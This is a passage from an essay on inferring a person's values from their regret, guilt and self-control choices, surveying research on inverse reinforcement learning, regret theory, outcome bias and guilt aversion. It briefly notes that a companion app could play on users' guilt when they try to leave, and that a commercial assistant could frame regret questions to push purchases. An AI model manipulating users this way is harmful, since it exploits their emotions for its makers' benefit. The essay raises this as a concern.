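Even a correct model of someone's weakness of will may not be enough to learn what they value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising one step later −16, and enjoying the benefits a step after that 30. The person discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1, so a value *t* steps away is divided by 1 + *t*. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. Once they are members, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Because the two evaluations disagree, it is unclear which course is best for this person. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in this way, their behaviour generally can't reveal enough about the reward to identify the right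 policy, however much of it we observe.

More recent research looks for conditions under which inference does work. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still learning to act well and so make more mistakes early on. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring such a person's preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on tasks where researchers already know the reward or can label it, so that it learns how behaviour relates to reward. That is sensible for a task with an agreed goal. For the late-night reader, the labels would have to come from someone's view of what the reader values, so they would already contain the normative assumption.

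The methods are still useful. Rawat and Rust report that a system that learned preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Drivers mostly want to arrive soon and safely, and few regret the route they took. The assumption that people roughly do what they want works well in cases like this, though it is least reliable for choices people feel guilty about.

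### Values that people make as they go

All these methods assume that the person has a reward for the program to find. Armstrong thinks that people's values are inconsistent and underdefined, so anyone trying to state them has to choose how to resolve the conflicts. Kanwal and Tran go further in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) and argue that people construct their preferences, partly by dealing with other people, tools and AI systems. People often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they weren't sure about it before. They also judge a medical treatment more favourably if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, even when the numbers are equivalent. On this view, asking people what they prefer can help form the preference.

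Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to pay attention to how an assistant changes people's preferences over time, and to keep those changes coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. These aims are reasonable, but they are also normative assumptions. The evidence also doesn't show that people can construct whatever values they like. A person who has planned an early night every evening for a year already has a more definite preference than someone with no fixed price for a coffee mug, who may settle on one when asked.

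Still, the assistant may influence the late-night reader's regret as well as record it. If it asks every morning, "Do you regret staying up?", it may teach someone who was content with their evenings to think of them as failures. In the Bayesian example, this would push the 20% chance of regret among people who value reading more towards 60%. The assistant would then hear more regret, but each instance would be weaker evidence of what the reader values.

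## Whether regret tracks bad decisions

In the Bayesian example, someone who values sleep more than reading had a 70% chance of regretting a late night. More than forty years of research in psychology and economics gives some idea of how far to trust a figure like that. Regret often follows bad decisions, but it also follows good decisions that turn out badly. It also changes with time, and people can come to regret the opposite of what they first regretted. And because people try to avoid regret, it affects their choices before an assistant sees them.

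### Choices already contain regret

In 1982 David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bell suggested that some choices look irrational only because economists describe the results in money alone. People may feel a loss when they learn that another option would have been better, and may be willing to give up some money to avoid that feeling.

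Loomes and Sugden put the feeling into the value of the option itself. *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (2025) uses a version of their formula to model vaccination. If option A pays *a*, and option B would have paid *b* in the same circumstances, then:

value of A = *a* − *R*(*b* − *a*)

*R* is the regret, which grows with how much better B would have been. If A turns out better, *R* is negative, so the person gets some extra pleasure from having chosen well.

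Suppose someone can have either $100 or a raffle ticket with a 15% chance of winning $600, and the organisers will announce the winning tickets either way. For simplicity, we ignore the extra pleasure and assume that missing out on *d* dollars feels as bad as losing *d*²/1000 dollars.

- **Taking the $100.** There is a 15% chance that the ticket would have won. The person would then have missed out on $500, which feels like losing $250. The value is 100 − 0.15 × 250 = 62.5.
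- **Taking the ticket.** It pays 0.15 × 600 = $90 on average. There is an 85% chance that it loses, and missing out on the $100 then feels like losing $10. The value is 90 − 0.85 × 10 = 81.5.

The person takes the ticket, even though it pays less on average. If they would never find out whether a ticket they turned down had won, they would feel no regret about taking the $100 and would choose it instead. The squaring matters because if regret were proportional to the money missed, and the person would learn the result either way, regret could never change which option they chose.

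So people's choices can depend on what they will find out afterwards, even if their tastes stay the same. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* describes an experiment that assigned 76 students in Amsterdam to three conditions with different feedback. The original researchers proposed that people choose the option that minimises regret, whether it is safe or risky. An assistant that saw someone take the raffle ticket might conclude that they enjoy long shots, when they only dread turning it down and then hearing their number read out.

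The same motive affects more serious choices. According to the 2025 vaccination model, the regret people expect to feel more reliably predicts whether they get vaccinated than how risky they think the disease is. In the flu vaccination study *Testing autonomous motivation as a mechanism of anticipated regret intervention techniques*, researchers asked one group to describe in their own words how they would feel, and 92.1% mentioned some regret.

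Past regret also changes choices, even in people who don't anticipate regret. *Once bitten, twice shy* discusses research on children who were old enough to feel regret but too young to anticipate it. These children switched to a different option after choosing one they regretted.

A person's choices and regrets are therefore not independent evidence of what they value. Suppose that on four nights out of ten, the late-night reader has something important to do the next morning, foresees the regret and goes to sleep. On the other six nights they read, and they regret it three times. If they had read on all ten nights, they would have regretted seven of them, so a developer who asked how they would feel about staying up on a typical night might arrive at the 70% in the Bayesian example. But the assistant sees only how they feel after the six nights they chose to read, and they regret half of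 those nights. If the developer used 50% instead, one regretted late night would raise the probability that they value sleep more to about 63%, rather than 70%.

An assistant that counted complaints about staying up late could also make the worse mistake of concluding that the people who most dread regret don't much care about sleep. Those people may rarely complain because they rarely stay up late.

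### How well people predict their regret

Regret affects a choice when a person expects to feel it, and people often expect the wrong amount. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2004) tested this in four studies. Most people think missing a train by a moment would be worse than missing it by a wide margin. Subway riders overestimated how much more regret and self-blame the near miss would cause, and students made the same mistake about nearly winning a contest. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise, which supports Howard's guess that regret is more reliable than satisfaction.

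People can overestimate or underestimate how much regret they will feel. In one study in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people whose reasonably high offers in a negotiation unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted. In another, students who got higher marks than they expected felt less joy and slightly more regret than they had predicted. The paper concludes that decision makers should discount the feelings they expect to have.

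These errors can make a choice worse by the person's own standards. Suppose the person with the raffle ticket would feel only a quarter of the regret they expect. The $100 would then be worth about 90.6 to them and the ticket about 87.9, so they should have taken the money. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst set aside choices that rest on bad forecasts, so the analyst could treat taking the ticket as a mistake.

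An assistant could compare the late-night reader's expected and actual regret by occasionally asking at midnight how much they expect to regret staying up, then asking the next day how much they actually regret it. If they expect to feel terrible but usually feel all right, their expected regret is poor evidence that staying up is a bad decision. It may still explain why they sometimes go to bed early when they would have been happy to read.

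### Bad decisions and bad luck

Even sincere regret may be about the result rather than the decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people can judge a decision separately from its result. They described medical decisions to 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead.

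The students rated the same decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, the difference was 0.70 points. It was smaller, but still present, when the patient had made the decision himself.

In a later experiment, 40 people rated decisions about money on a scale from −30 to 30. A man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he learns the gamble's result even if he takes the $200.

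| He chooses | The gamble | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | Wins | 7.5 |
| The gamble | Loses | −6.5 |
| $200 | Would have won | 9.3 |
| $200 | Would have lost | 15.1 |

The last two rows are especially relevant to regret. The man gets $200 in both, but people thought less of his decision when he could have had more.

Outcomes affected how people judged a decision-maker, even when the loser had reasoned better than the winner. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student drawing cards for both of them. Each would get $20 if the card was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the other student draws first from the unknown deck and then switches. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has more black cards, but not after a red one. So a student who switches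 after losing has reasoned better than one who switches after winning. Yet of the 29 people who read that the student won, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that this bias affects judgements independently of hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it was. Someone who stays up late reading and gets an emergency call at six can make both mistakes. They may think they should have seen the call coming. Even if they accept that they couldn't have, they may also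 think less of their decision to read.

All these people were judging somebody else's decisions. Baron and Hershey did not test whether people judge their own decisions the same way, though they cite earlier experiments suggesting this. The effect could be weaker for one's own decisions, because people avoid blaming themselves, or stronger, because they have to live with the result.

Learning from results is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome can be a sign that the decision-maker knew of a danger we don't, and that a run of outcomes can show how likely something is. If the late-night reader gets an early call one morning in five, they should start to take that risk into account. But outcomes alone don't show how much a person minds them. Only the reader's reaction can show how much the lost sleep matters to them.

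An assistant could look for regret that doesn't depend on luck. Suppose it has a record of 20 of the reader's late nights, and something unforeseeable went wrong the morning after four of them. The reader regretted all four nights. If they regretted only two of the other 16, they mostly regret the bad luck. If they regretted 14, they probably object to the late nights themselves. The four bad mornings barely help distinguish these two cases, although they are likely to produce the most vivid complaints.

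It is better to ask people to judge a decision before they know how it turned out. For the late-night reader, that means asking in the short interval after they put the phone down and before the day has gone well or badly. It would be simpler to ask them afterwards to ignore the outcome and judge the decision on what they knew at midnight. Baron and Hershey recommend this, but their own results suggest that it won't be enough. They asked eight of the students in their first experiment whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no. Four of the eight said they had not taken outcomes into account, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

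Regret also depends on what people imagine would have happened otherwise. *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) reports work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede, who found that people may feel less regret when they can see how the option they rejected turned out. Presumably the real alternative is often less attractive than the imagined one. The late-night reader never sees the morning they would have had after seven hours' sleep, and may imagine being clear-headed. If their messages after early nights are just as grumpy, the extra sleep would probably have helped less than they think.

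### Regretting what one did and what one didn't do

A person's regrets also change over time. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* (1994) that people regret their actions more at first but their failures to act more in the long run. In one study, they asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, to think of the action and the failure to act that they most regretted from the past week, and to say which they regretted more. They then asked the same about each person's whole life.

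In *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, Richardson and Gilovich (2023) repeated this with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago science museum. Some wrote about the last few days and others about their life so far, then each hung their card on one of two pegs.

| People who regretted the action more | Recent regrets | Lifetime regrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ithaca, 32 people | 53% | 16% |
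| Chicago, 2,600 people | 58% | 51% |

In both studies, people were more likely to regret an action when they thought about the recent past than when they thought about their whole lives. But the difference was 37 percentage points in Ithaca and only 7 in Chicago, where lifetime regrets were split almost evenly between actions and inactions. Richardson and Gilovich suggest that many of the Chicago participants, who were visiting a family museum, were too young to have developed long-term regrets.

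Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman had also tried to replicate the 1994 work, with 988 Americans, according to the news site Silicon Canals. Three of the four studies they repeated supported the pattern, though with weaker effects. In the fourth, the Ithaca study, people's answers about their own regrets hardly changed between the two periods. The pattern is probably real, but it is too weak to predict how a particular person's regrets will change.

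Richardson and Gilovich suggest that regrets over inaction might last because people do more to repair the actions they regret, romanticise what would have happened if they had acted, and later see the worries that held them back as less serious. Suppose the late-night reader was afraid of seeming lazy, so they never asked their employer for a later start. Ten years later, they may think this fear was silly. Their regret reflects better information if they have since learned that the employer would have agreed, but not if they have just forgotten how precarious the job was.

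Regrets over action and inaction also feel different. Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, in *Varieties of regret*, found that regrets over actions mainly bring "hot" emotions such as anger. Kahneman had argued that long-term regrets over inaction are mostly wistful and don't trouble people much. An assistant that learned from unprompted messages would probably encounter too many regrets over recent actions, because people are more likely to complain while they are angry.

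The wording of a question could also affect which regrets people report. Someone who reads novels until two in the morning has also failed to go to bed, so "What did you do last night that you wish you hadn't?" and "What do you wish you had done?" might bring different answers. An assistant that asks only the first question may never learn that the person wishes they had asked to start work later, which might let them have both the novels and the sleep.

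### Regretting too much self-control

Keinan and Kivetz argue in *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006) that in the long run people often regret resisting temptation, though most people assume they will regret giving in. Hyperopia, the medical word for long-sightedness, here means giving too much weight to the future.

In one study, Keinan and Kivetz asked 63 people at an airport and a park to recall either a time when they chose work over pleasure or a time when they chose pleasure over work. Some recalled a choice from the previous week, and others one from at least five years before. They then rated how they now felt about the choice from 1 to 7.

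| Choice and feeling | Last week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Chose pleasure: regret | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Chose pleasure: guilt | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Chose work: regret | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chose work: sense of missing out | 2.9 | 4.3 |

People felt less regret about old pleasures than recent ones, but more regret about old work than recent work. Keinan and Kivetz attribute this to guilt about indulgence fading while the sense of having missed out lasts or grows.

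The study compares different people with different memories, rather than following the same people for five years. Most people can't recall an ordinary evening at the office from five years ago, but they may well remember missing a friend's wedding for work. So the older choices people recalled could have been more regrettable from the start.

A second study largely avoids this problem, because everyone judged the same kind of event. Keinan and Kivetz asked 69 students about either the winter break that had ended the week before or the one from the previous year. The students rated statements such as "I should have studied more" and "I should have traveled more" from 1 to 5. For the recent break, regret about not being more virtuous was stronger by half a point. For the previous year's, regret about not having more fun was stronger by 0.7. Among 24 alumni thinking back forty years, regret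 about not having more fun was stronger by an even wider margin. But these alumni had all graduated and chosen to attend a reunion. Someone who had failed their exams after spending winter break having fun might have answered differently.

Keinan and Kivetz believe that distance in time helps people see the pattern in their lives and notice how much pleasure they have given up. Alternatively, people may forget the downsides of indulging as time passes. A student thinking about last year's break has already handed in the essay and may have forgotten the panic of writing it. Both explanations fit the ratings. To distinguish them, we could remind people of the downsides and see whether their regret about indulging returned. An assistant that had kept the late-night reader's messages from March could do this in September, if the reader agreed.

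They acknowledge that their claim has limits. They expect people to regret compulsive shopping that leaves them deep in debt, or smoking that makes them seriously ill, even in the long run. A single late night is more like eating a slice of chocolate cake, but years of late nights might cause lasting regret, as smoking can.

Because people's regrets change with time, whoever chooses the time frame for a question about regret can influence the answer and even what the person does next. Keinan and Kivetz, in *Remedying Hyperopia* (2008), ran two field experiments, one at a shopping mall and one around Thanksgiving. People who thought about what they would regret in the long term chose pleasurable purchases over practical ones more often, and spent more. According to *Regulatory Focus and Timing of Self-Control Regrets*, a student thesis, people also indulged more when they imagined their regret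 in ten years than the next day. A bookshop would have a commercial reason to make its AI assistant ask about regret in ten years, while a sleep app would have one to make its assistant ask about tomorrow.

### Ten years of late nights

Suppose the late-night reader keeps this up for ten years. Each morning they are tired, perhaps guilty, and wish they had slept. A year later they have forgotten any particular morning, but they remember the novel. After ten years, they might say they are glad they read so much when they had the chance. A neighbour who turned off the light at eleven every night might envy them and regret not staying up for a few good books.

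They could also come to regret it more. If they fell asleep at the wheel and crashed in the ninth year, they might regret every late night before the accident, including those that did no harm. If they were promoted instead, the same nights might seem harmless, or even part of why they succeeded. The accident would be a fair reason to criticize the earlier nights only if the person could have foreseen it, for example because they had already been nodding off in the car.

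Harman's and Hinchman's examples make it hard to say simply that the older person is entitled to overrule the younger one. Whether or not they are, the change affects what an assistant can learn from regret now. If the reader's regret disappears as soon as they have caught up on sleep, they may have been reporting how tired they were. If it disappears over several years, they may have realised that the reading was worth it, or forgotten how much the lost sleep affected them.

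An assistant can't wait ten years to learn whether someone still regrets staying up late to read, but it can ask about last winter's late nights in July, when the person is rested and no longer remembers which mornings went badly. It should also ask about the evenings when they put the phone down at eleven, or it will hear only about the reading they regret and not about the reading they missed. If they still wish in July that they had slept more, and don't miss the chapters they gave up, that is much better evidence of what they value than a complaint at seven in the morning.

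## Whether guilt shows a person's own values

Suppose the late-night reader has promised their partner to stop reading in bed at midnight, because the phone's light keeps the partner awake. If they read until two, they may regret the lost sleep and also feel guilty. Unlike regret, guilt always involves a standard that the person feels bound by, and often somebody they have let down. An assistant could therefore learn from the reader's guilt that they care about their partner's sleep, which it couldn't learn from the reading history or from complaints about tiredness. But the reader might not choose to live by the standard they feel bound by.

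Morton, in *Cousins of Regret*, suggests that a person who feels guilty imagines an authority figure condemning them for something they did. This figure need not exist, and a real one may not deserve the authority the person gives them. In remorse, the person imagines the action from the point of view of whoever it affected. Someone who reads late at night might feel remorse while picturing their partner lying awake, or guilt while picturing a parent who used to come in and switch off the light. They could describe both feelings to an assistant as guilt. Morton adds that people can have such feelings without believing the thoughts that go with them, just as someone can be terrified of a tiny spider they know is harmless.

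### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

In 1990 the philosopher Allan Gibbard distinguished between accepting a norm and being in its grip. Rudy-Hiller adapts this distinction to Sripada's account of caring. On his version, someone accepts a norm if it moves them because it fits or serves something they care about. They are in its grip if it moves them in some other way, such as through peer pressure or habits they learned as a child. His example is a person who has kept strictly kosher since childhood and suddenly realises that the rules mean nothing to them.

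Until that day, an observer would have had little reason to doubt that this person valued the rules. The person had followed them for years and would probably have felt guilty after eating the wrong thing, but both the choices and the guilt would have been misleading. Knowing where the norm came from wouldn't have helped much either, because many people who learned dietary law from their parents care about it deeply. Rudy-Hiller accepts that upbringing can give people cares as well as habits.

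An observer could learn more from what makes the guilt come and go. If the late-night reader feels guilty because they care about their partner's sleep, the guilt should fade when they read in the living room, where the light wakes nobody. If the guilt comes from a childhood rule about bedtime, they may feel just as guilty there.

It may also help to ask how the person would feel if the rule no longer applied. Relief alone is weak evidence that they feel bound by the rule without endorsing it, since someone who visits a sick uncle out of real concern may still be glad of a week off. Looking for another way to serve the rule's purpose, such as phoning him, would be stronger evidence that they care about that purpose.

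### Guilt after giving in to temptation

In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues had 205 adults wear beepers for a week and report their desires, 7,827 in all. A desire counted as a temptation if it conflicted with the person's other goals, as when someone on a diet wants pie. Most desires were not temptations. People tended to resist the ones that were, with mixed success.

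In the same data, people gained considerably less happiness from giving in to a temptation than from satisfying a desire without conflict. Guilt, pride and regret together statistically accounted for the difference. But regret alone would not have shown who had given in, because it averaged 0.87 after people gave in and 0.96 after they resisted, compared with 0.17 after they satisfied a desire without conflict. Making a difficult choice may be unpleasant whatever people choose. *Spoiling the Pleasure of Success* reports five studies linking conflict over what to eat with negative feelings.

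Guilt is more closely tied to the lapse than regret is. *How Anticipated Emotions Guide Self-Control Judgments* found that people typically feel pleasure and guilt about giving in, and pride and frustration about resisting. So if the late-night reader feels guilty, an assistant has better reason to think they broke a standard than if they only feel regret.

The amount of guilt is harder to interpret. Hofmann and colleagues found that personality generally influenced how strongly people felt desire and conflict more than whether they resisted or gave in. They had expected perfectionists, who hold unrealistically high standards, to feel more conflict. Tracy and Ibasco (2026) found that people felt more guilt or shame when they fell below expectations than when they met or exceeded them. So two people could value sleep equally and read until the same hour, yet one could feel much guiltier because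 they expect more of themselves. An assistant would do better to compare a person's guilt about reading late with their guilt about other things than with other people's guilt.

People also feel guilty about breaking plans. In *Understanding the role of guilt and shame in physical activity self-regulation*, 175 adults reported more guilt about a day when they skipped exercise they had intended to do than about a day when they did it. We would expect this if they cared about exercise, but also if a doctor had talked them into the plan.

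If guilt reflects a goal that the person really holds, we might expect them to pursue it harder afterwards, but the evidence on this is unsettled. FORRT's *How Guilt and Pride Shape Subsequent Self-Control*, an entry in a database of replications, records a mixed result for a 2025 replication in Japan of an earlier study. A comparison of the two studies suggested that guilt indirectly led people to treat the goal as more important and to resist temptation more the next time. This would not show whether the goal had mattered to them all along or guilt had made it seem more important.

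### The same feeling from two sources

People can feel guilty both for checking their messages and for not checking them. In *Too Much or Too Little Messaging*, Halfmann, Meier and Reinecke asked 315 people to imagine eight situations and rate their guilt from 1 to 7. People expected to feel guiltier about checking messages while studying for an important exam (5.20) than while reading fiction in their free time (3.69). They also expected to feel somewhat guilty about not checking messages, more so when they had received notifications or expected a friend to write (2.82) than when they hadn't (2.04). The first kind of guilt comes from the person's own goals and the second from what others expect, but someone could report either by saying "I feel guilty about my phone".

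A second experiment put 114 students in a real situation. The experimenter kept them waiting for about 20 minutes and told some of them that they would soon take an intelligence test they could practise for. Students who used messaging apps felt slightly guiltier than those who didn't (1.50 against 1.16 on a scale from 1 to 5), but having the chance to practise instead didn't make them feel guiltier. Perhaps they cared less about the test than people do about an important exam. The experiment suggests that people's predictions of guilt are a poor substitute for asking them after something has happened.

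Halfmann and colleagues also tried to make some students feel that they ought to be available, by having the experimenter's phone receive messages. This didn't work, so they could not properly test guilt about failing to reply. In an exploratory analysis, students who felt more obliged to be available felt guiltier, even after allowing for how much they had messaged. Their guilt may partly have reflected the pressure they felt.

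An assistant could ask about that pressure directly. Lutz, Schneider and Halfmann, in *Staying healthy despite social pressure to be available*, showed people a chat with missed calls and an unanswered message, and asked whether they felt unwanted pressure from others. If the late-night reader reports unwanted pressure over their promise to their partner, that is some evidence that they are in the grip of the norm, but it isn't conclusive, because people can resent a reminder of something they care about.

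### Guilt about letting someone down

The strongest reason for an assistant to pay attention to guilt is that guilt can reveal concern for others that a person's choices hide. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, set out a model of guilt that shows how this could happen. In their experiment, students played in anonymous pairs, as A and B. If A opts out, each gets $5. If A opts in, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die, which gives A $12 unless it comes up 1. A never learns what B chose, and could end up with nothing even if B rolled.

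Charness and Dufwenberg assume that B feels guilty about giving A less than A expected. Suppose B thinks that A puts the probability of B rolling at *τ*. Rolling gives A $10 on average, so B thinks that A expects 10*τ* dollars. If *γ* is B's sensitivity to guilt, then:

value to B of taking the $14 = 14 − 10*γτ*

B will roll if taking the money is worth less to them than the $10 they get for rolling. Suppose two Bs both think that A expects them to roll with a probability of 60%. The first has a *γ* of zero and feels no guilt. The second has a *γ* of 0.5, so their guilt feels like losing $3, and taking the $14 is worth $11 to them. Both take the money, and they would look equally selfish from a record of their choices. Only the second B's guilt shows that they cared about letting A down.

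In the experiment, 44% of 45 Bs chose to roll when nobody could send messages, and 67% of 42 did when B could write to A first. The Bs who rolled also thought A had a higher expectation that they would. With messages, they put that expectation at 73% on average, compared with 45% among the Bs who took the money. Charness and Dufwenberg concluded that people try to live up to what others expect of them to avoid guilt. Promises seemed to matter most. Across two versions of the game with messages from B, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise, though people who already meant to roll may have been more willing to promise.

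In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) offered another explanation for the link between expectations and choices. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so a generous B may suppose that most Bs are generous and that A expects generosity. B's belief about what A expects would then result from B's generosity rather than cause it.

To rule this out, Ellingsen and colleagues told people what their partner had actually guessed. The partners had made their guesses without knowing that anyone would see them, so they had no reason to exaggerate. If people want to avoid letting others down, those who see a higher guess should be more generous.

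| Game | Pairs | Correlation between guess and generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing money with a stranger | 84 | −0.08 |
| Returning money to someone who sent some | 88 | 0.09 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's game | 44 | −0.07 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. In the last game, the Bs who rolled had seen slightly *lower* guesses than those who took the money (42% against 46% on average). Weighting the three results by size gives a correlation of about −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.14, so any effect of a stranger's expectations was probably small.

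These experiments count against the idea that people are more generous to strangers who expect more. They measured choices and beliefs but not feelings, so the students could still have felt guilty for other reasons. A stranger's hopeful guess may not seem to create an obligation. A partner who expects the late-night reader to keep a promise has a better claim, because the reader made the promise.

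Research on promises gives this distinction some support. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that changes in what the other person expects can't explain the effect of a promise, and suggested that people want to keep their word for its own sake. But Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, found that people who could send only a bare promise behaved much like people who couldn't send anything. Charness and Dufwenberg took their results as mainly supporting guilt aversion, with some support for a dislike of lying.

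If guilt depends on what others expect, it will vary for reasons unrelated to how much the person cares. Charness and Dufwenberg note that poker players expect each other to bluff, so a player can deceive the others without feeling guilty. A partner could make the late-night reader feel guiltier by expecting more of them, and a companion app could make a user feel guiltier by appealing to guilt when they try to leave. An assistant that learned from this guilt would partly learn what other people, or the app's makers, wanted.

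### Guilt without wrongdoing

People can also feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. This fits the American philosopher Robert Adams's view, as described in Moral Apologetics' *Robert Adams, Finite and Infinite Goods*, that guilt is properly an objective moral condition, which guilty feelings can help us understand.

Someone with survivor guilt may feel guilty for being alive after a crash that killed a friend. Williams's lorry driver caused a death, but the survivor may only have been sitting in a different seat. Their guilt is good evidence that they loved their friend, but not that they chose badly or would value having died instead. An assistant that tried to reduce the guilt might steer the survivor away from the friend's family, even though visiting the family could be what the survivor most wants to do.

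Scrupulosity is obsessive moral or religious guilt, and clinicians often treat it as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone who has it may feel guilty about a stray thought, confess it, feel better for an hour and then worry that they left something out. Suppose the late-night reader has scrupulosity and asks an assistant every night whether it was wrong to enjoy a novel about adultery. In other cases, recurring regret was a useful sign of a lapse, but here the disorder makes the guilt recur. An assistant that treated the guilt as evidence of the reader's values might start filtering out such novels, which would confirm the reader's fear.

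An assistant also shouldn't dismiss everything the person feels. People with scrupulosity often care a great deal about being good, and their guilt may reflect this even though it misleads them about what being good requires. The assistant can take that value seriously without accepting that a novel violates it, and can suggest professional help instead of giving the same reassurance every night.

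### Checking where the guilt comes from

Three checks could make guilt better evidence of what a person values. Each helps rule out a different source of guilt other than the person's own values, but none has been fully tested.

| Check | What it helps to rule out | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The guilt survives reflection | A passing reaction or an unexamined habit | Partly tested: guilt about indulgence fades with distance |
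| It persists in private | Fear of what others will think | Partly tested: people keep promises when nobody can identify them |
| The person would want others to feel it in the same situation | Illness, or a standard they apply only to themselves | Only proposed |

The evidence on reflection comes from Keinan and Kivetz, who studied the passage of time more than careful thought and did not test whether the guilt that remains is a better guide to what people endorse. Reflection can also strengthen unsound guilt. Someone with scrupulosity may spend hours examining their conscience and become more convinced that they have sinned, so an assistant shouldn't treat long reflection as a sign that the guilt is sound.

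*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* offers the best evidence on privacy. It reports a repeat of Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment under double-blind conditions, designed to remove the influence of onlookers. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so people seem to have reasons of their own for keeping promises, though the experiment doesn't show that guilt is one of them. Being found out tends to heighten shame more than guilt, so a feeling that appears only when others might know could be shame that the person calls guilt. But guilt that persists in private can still come from a norm the person has absorbed without accepting it. The person who kept kosher from childhood, for example, might have felt guilty about eating a bacon sandwich even in a city where nobody knew them.

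The last check is to have people apply their standard to somebody else. A survivor would probably not want another passenger to feel guilty for living, and a person with scrupulosity might be horrified to see a friend lose a night's sleep over a stray thought. The two situations have to match in relevant ways, including any promises the person has made. Someone who vowed to give up meat may feel guilty about breaking the vow without thinking that every meat-eater should feel guilty.

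A person could pass all three checks and still have a bad standard. Huckleberry Finn, who felt guilty about helping Jim escape slavery, might have passed them. At best, the checks show that someone accepts a norm, and they may accept it because they have never come across a better one.

The late-night reader's guilt would be good evidence that they care about their partner's sleep if it stopped when they moved to the sofa, if it still seemed right to them on a quiet Sunday, and if they would expect anyone who had made the same promise to feel it too. But an assistant could learn almost nothing from this guilt about how much the reader values their own sleep, because they might happily go on reading until two if their partner bought an eye mask and slept soundly.

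## What people do when they can restrain or correct their choices

Someone who trusts choices can discount the late-night reader's guilt and regret as things the reader only feels or says. It is harder to discount the reader paying in the afternoon to have their phone lock at eleven. That is also a choice, and it makes little sense unless they expect to choose badly at night. Economists call this a commitment device. If people pay for such devices, their own choices give those who trust choices a reason to distrust some of them. But if people who say every morning that they regret reading late turn down a free lock in the afternoon, their stated regret looks like a poorer guide to what they value.

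### Limits on phone use

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through ads that didn't hint that the study was about phones. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and they averaged 153 minutes a day on these in total. At the start, 42% said they used their phone the right amount, and nearly all the rest said too much. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments, so some participants got both and some got neither.

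- **Bonus.** A quarter of participants could earn $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 for every hour they gave up.
- **Limit.** Sixty per cent could set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, some could extend it immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Nobody paid them to set a limit.

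The bonus reduced use of the six apps by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Of the people who could set limits, 89% at some point chose ones strict enough to affect them, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, though about four in ten would give up nothing. Both treatments made people less likely to report losing sleep because of their phones.

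People often overrode their limits, which could be a reason to trust the choices they made in the moment. Their use fell by about 22 minutes a day, but would have fallen by about 53 if they had kept to the limits. They spent about half of the time they saved on other apps. But most people who had the feature kept their limits in place for the following day, although they could have removed them if they had thought at noon that the limits were a mistake. Only about 4% opted out permanently.

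### How much use people would rather avoid

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps. They reach this figure in three steps.

1. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut daily use by 56 minutes. At that rate, it would take about $2.68 an hour to cut it by a full hour.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits cut daily use by 24.3 minutes. A charge of 2.68 × 24.3/60, or about $1.09 an hour, would have had the same effect. This is the estimate of temptation, meaning how much more an hour on the apps seems to be worth in the moment than it did in advance.
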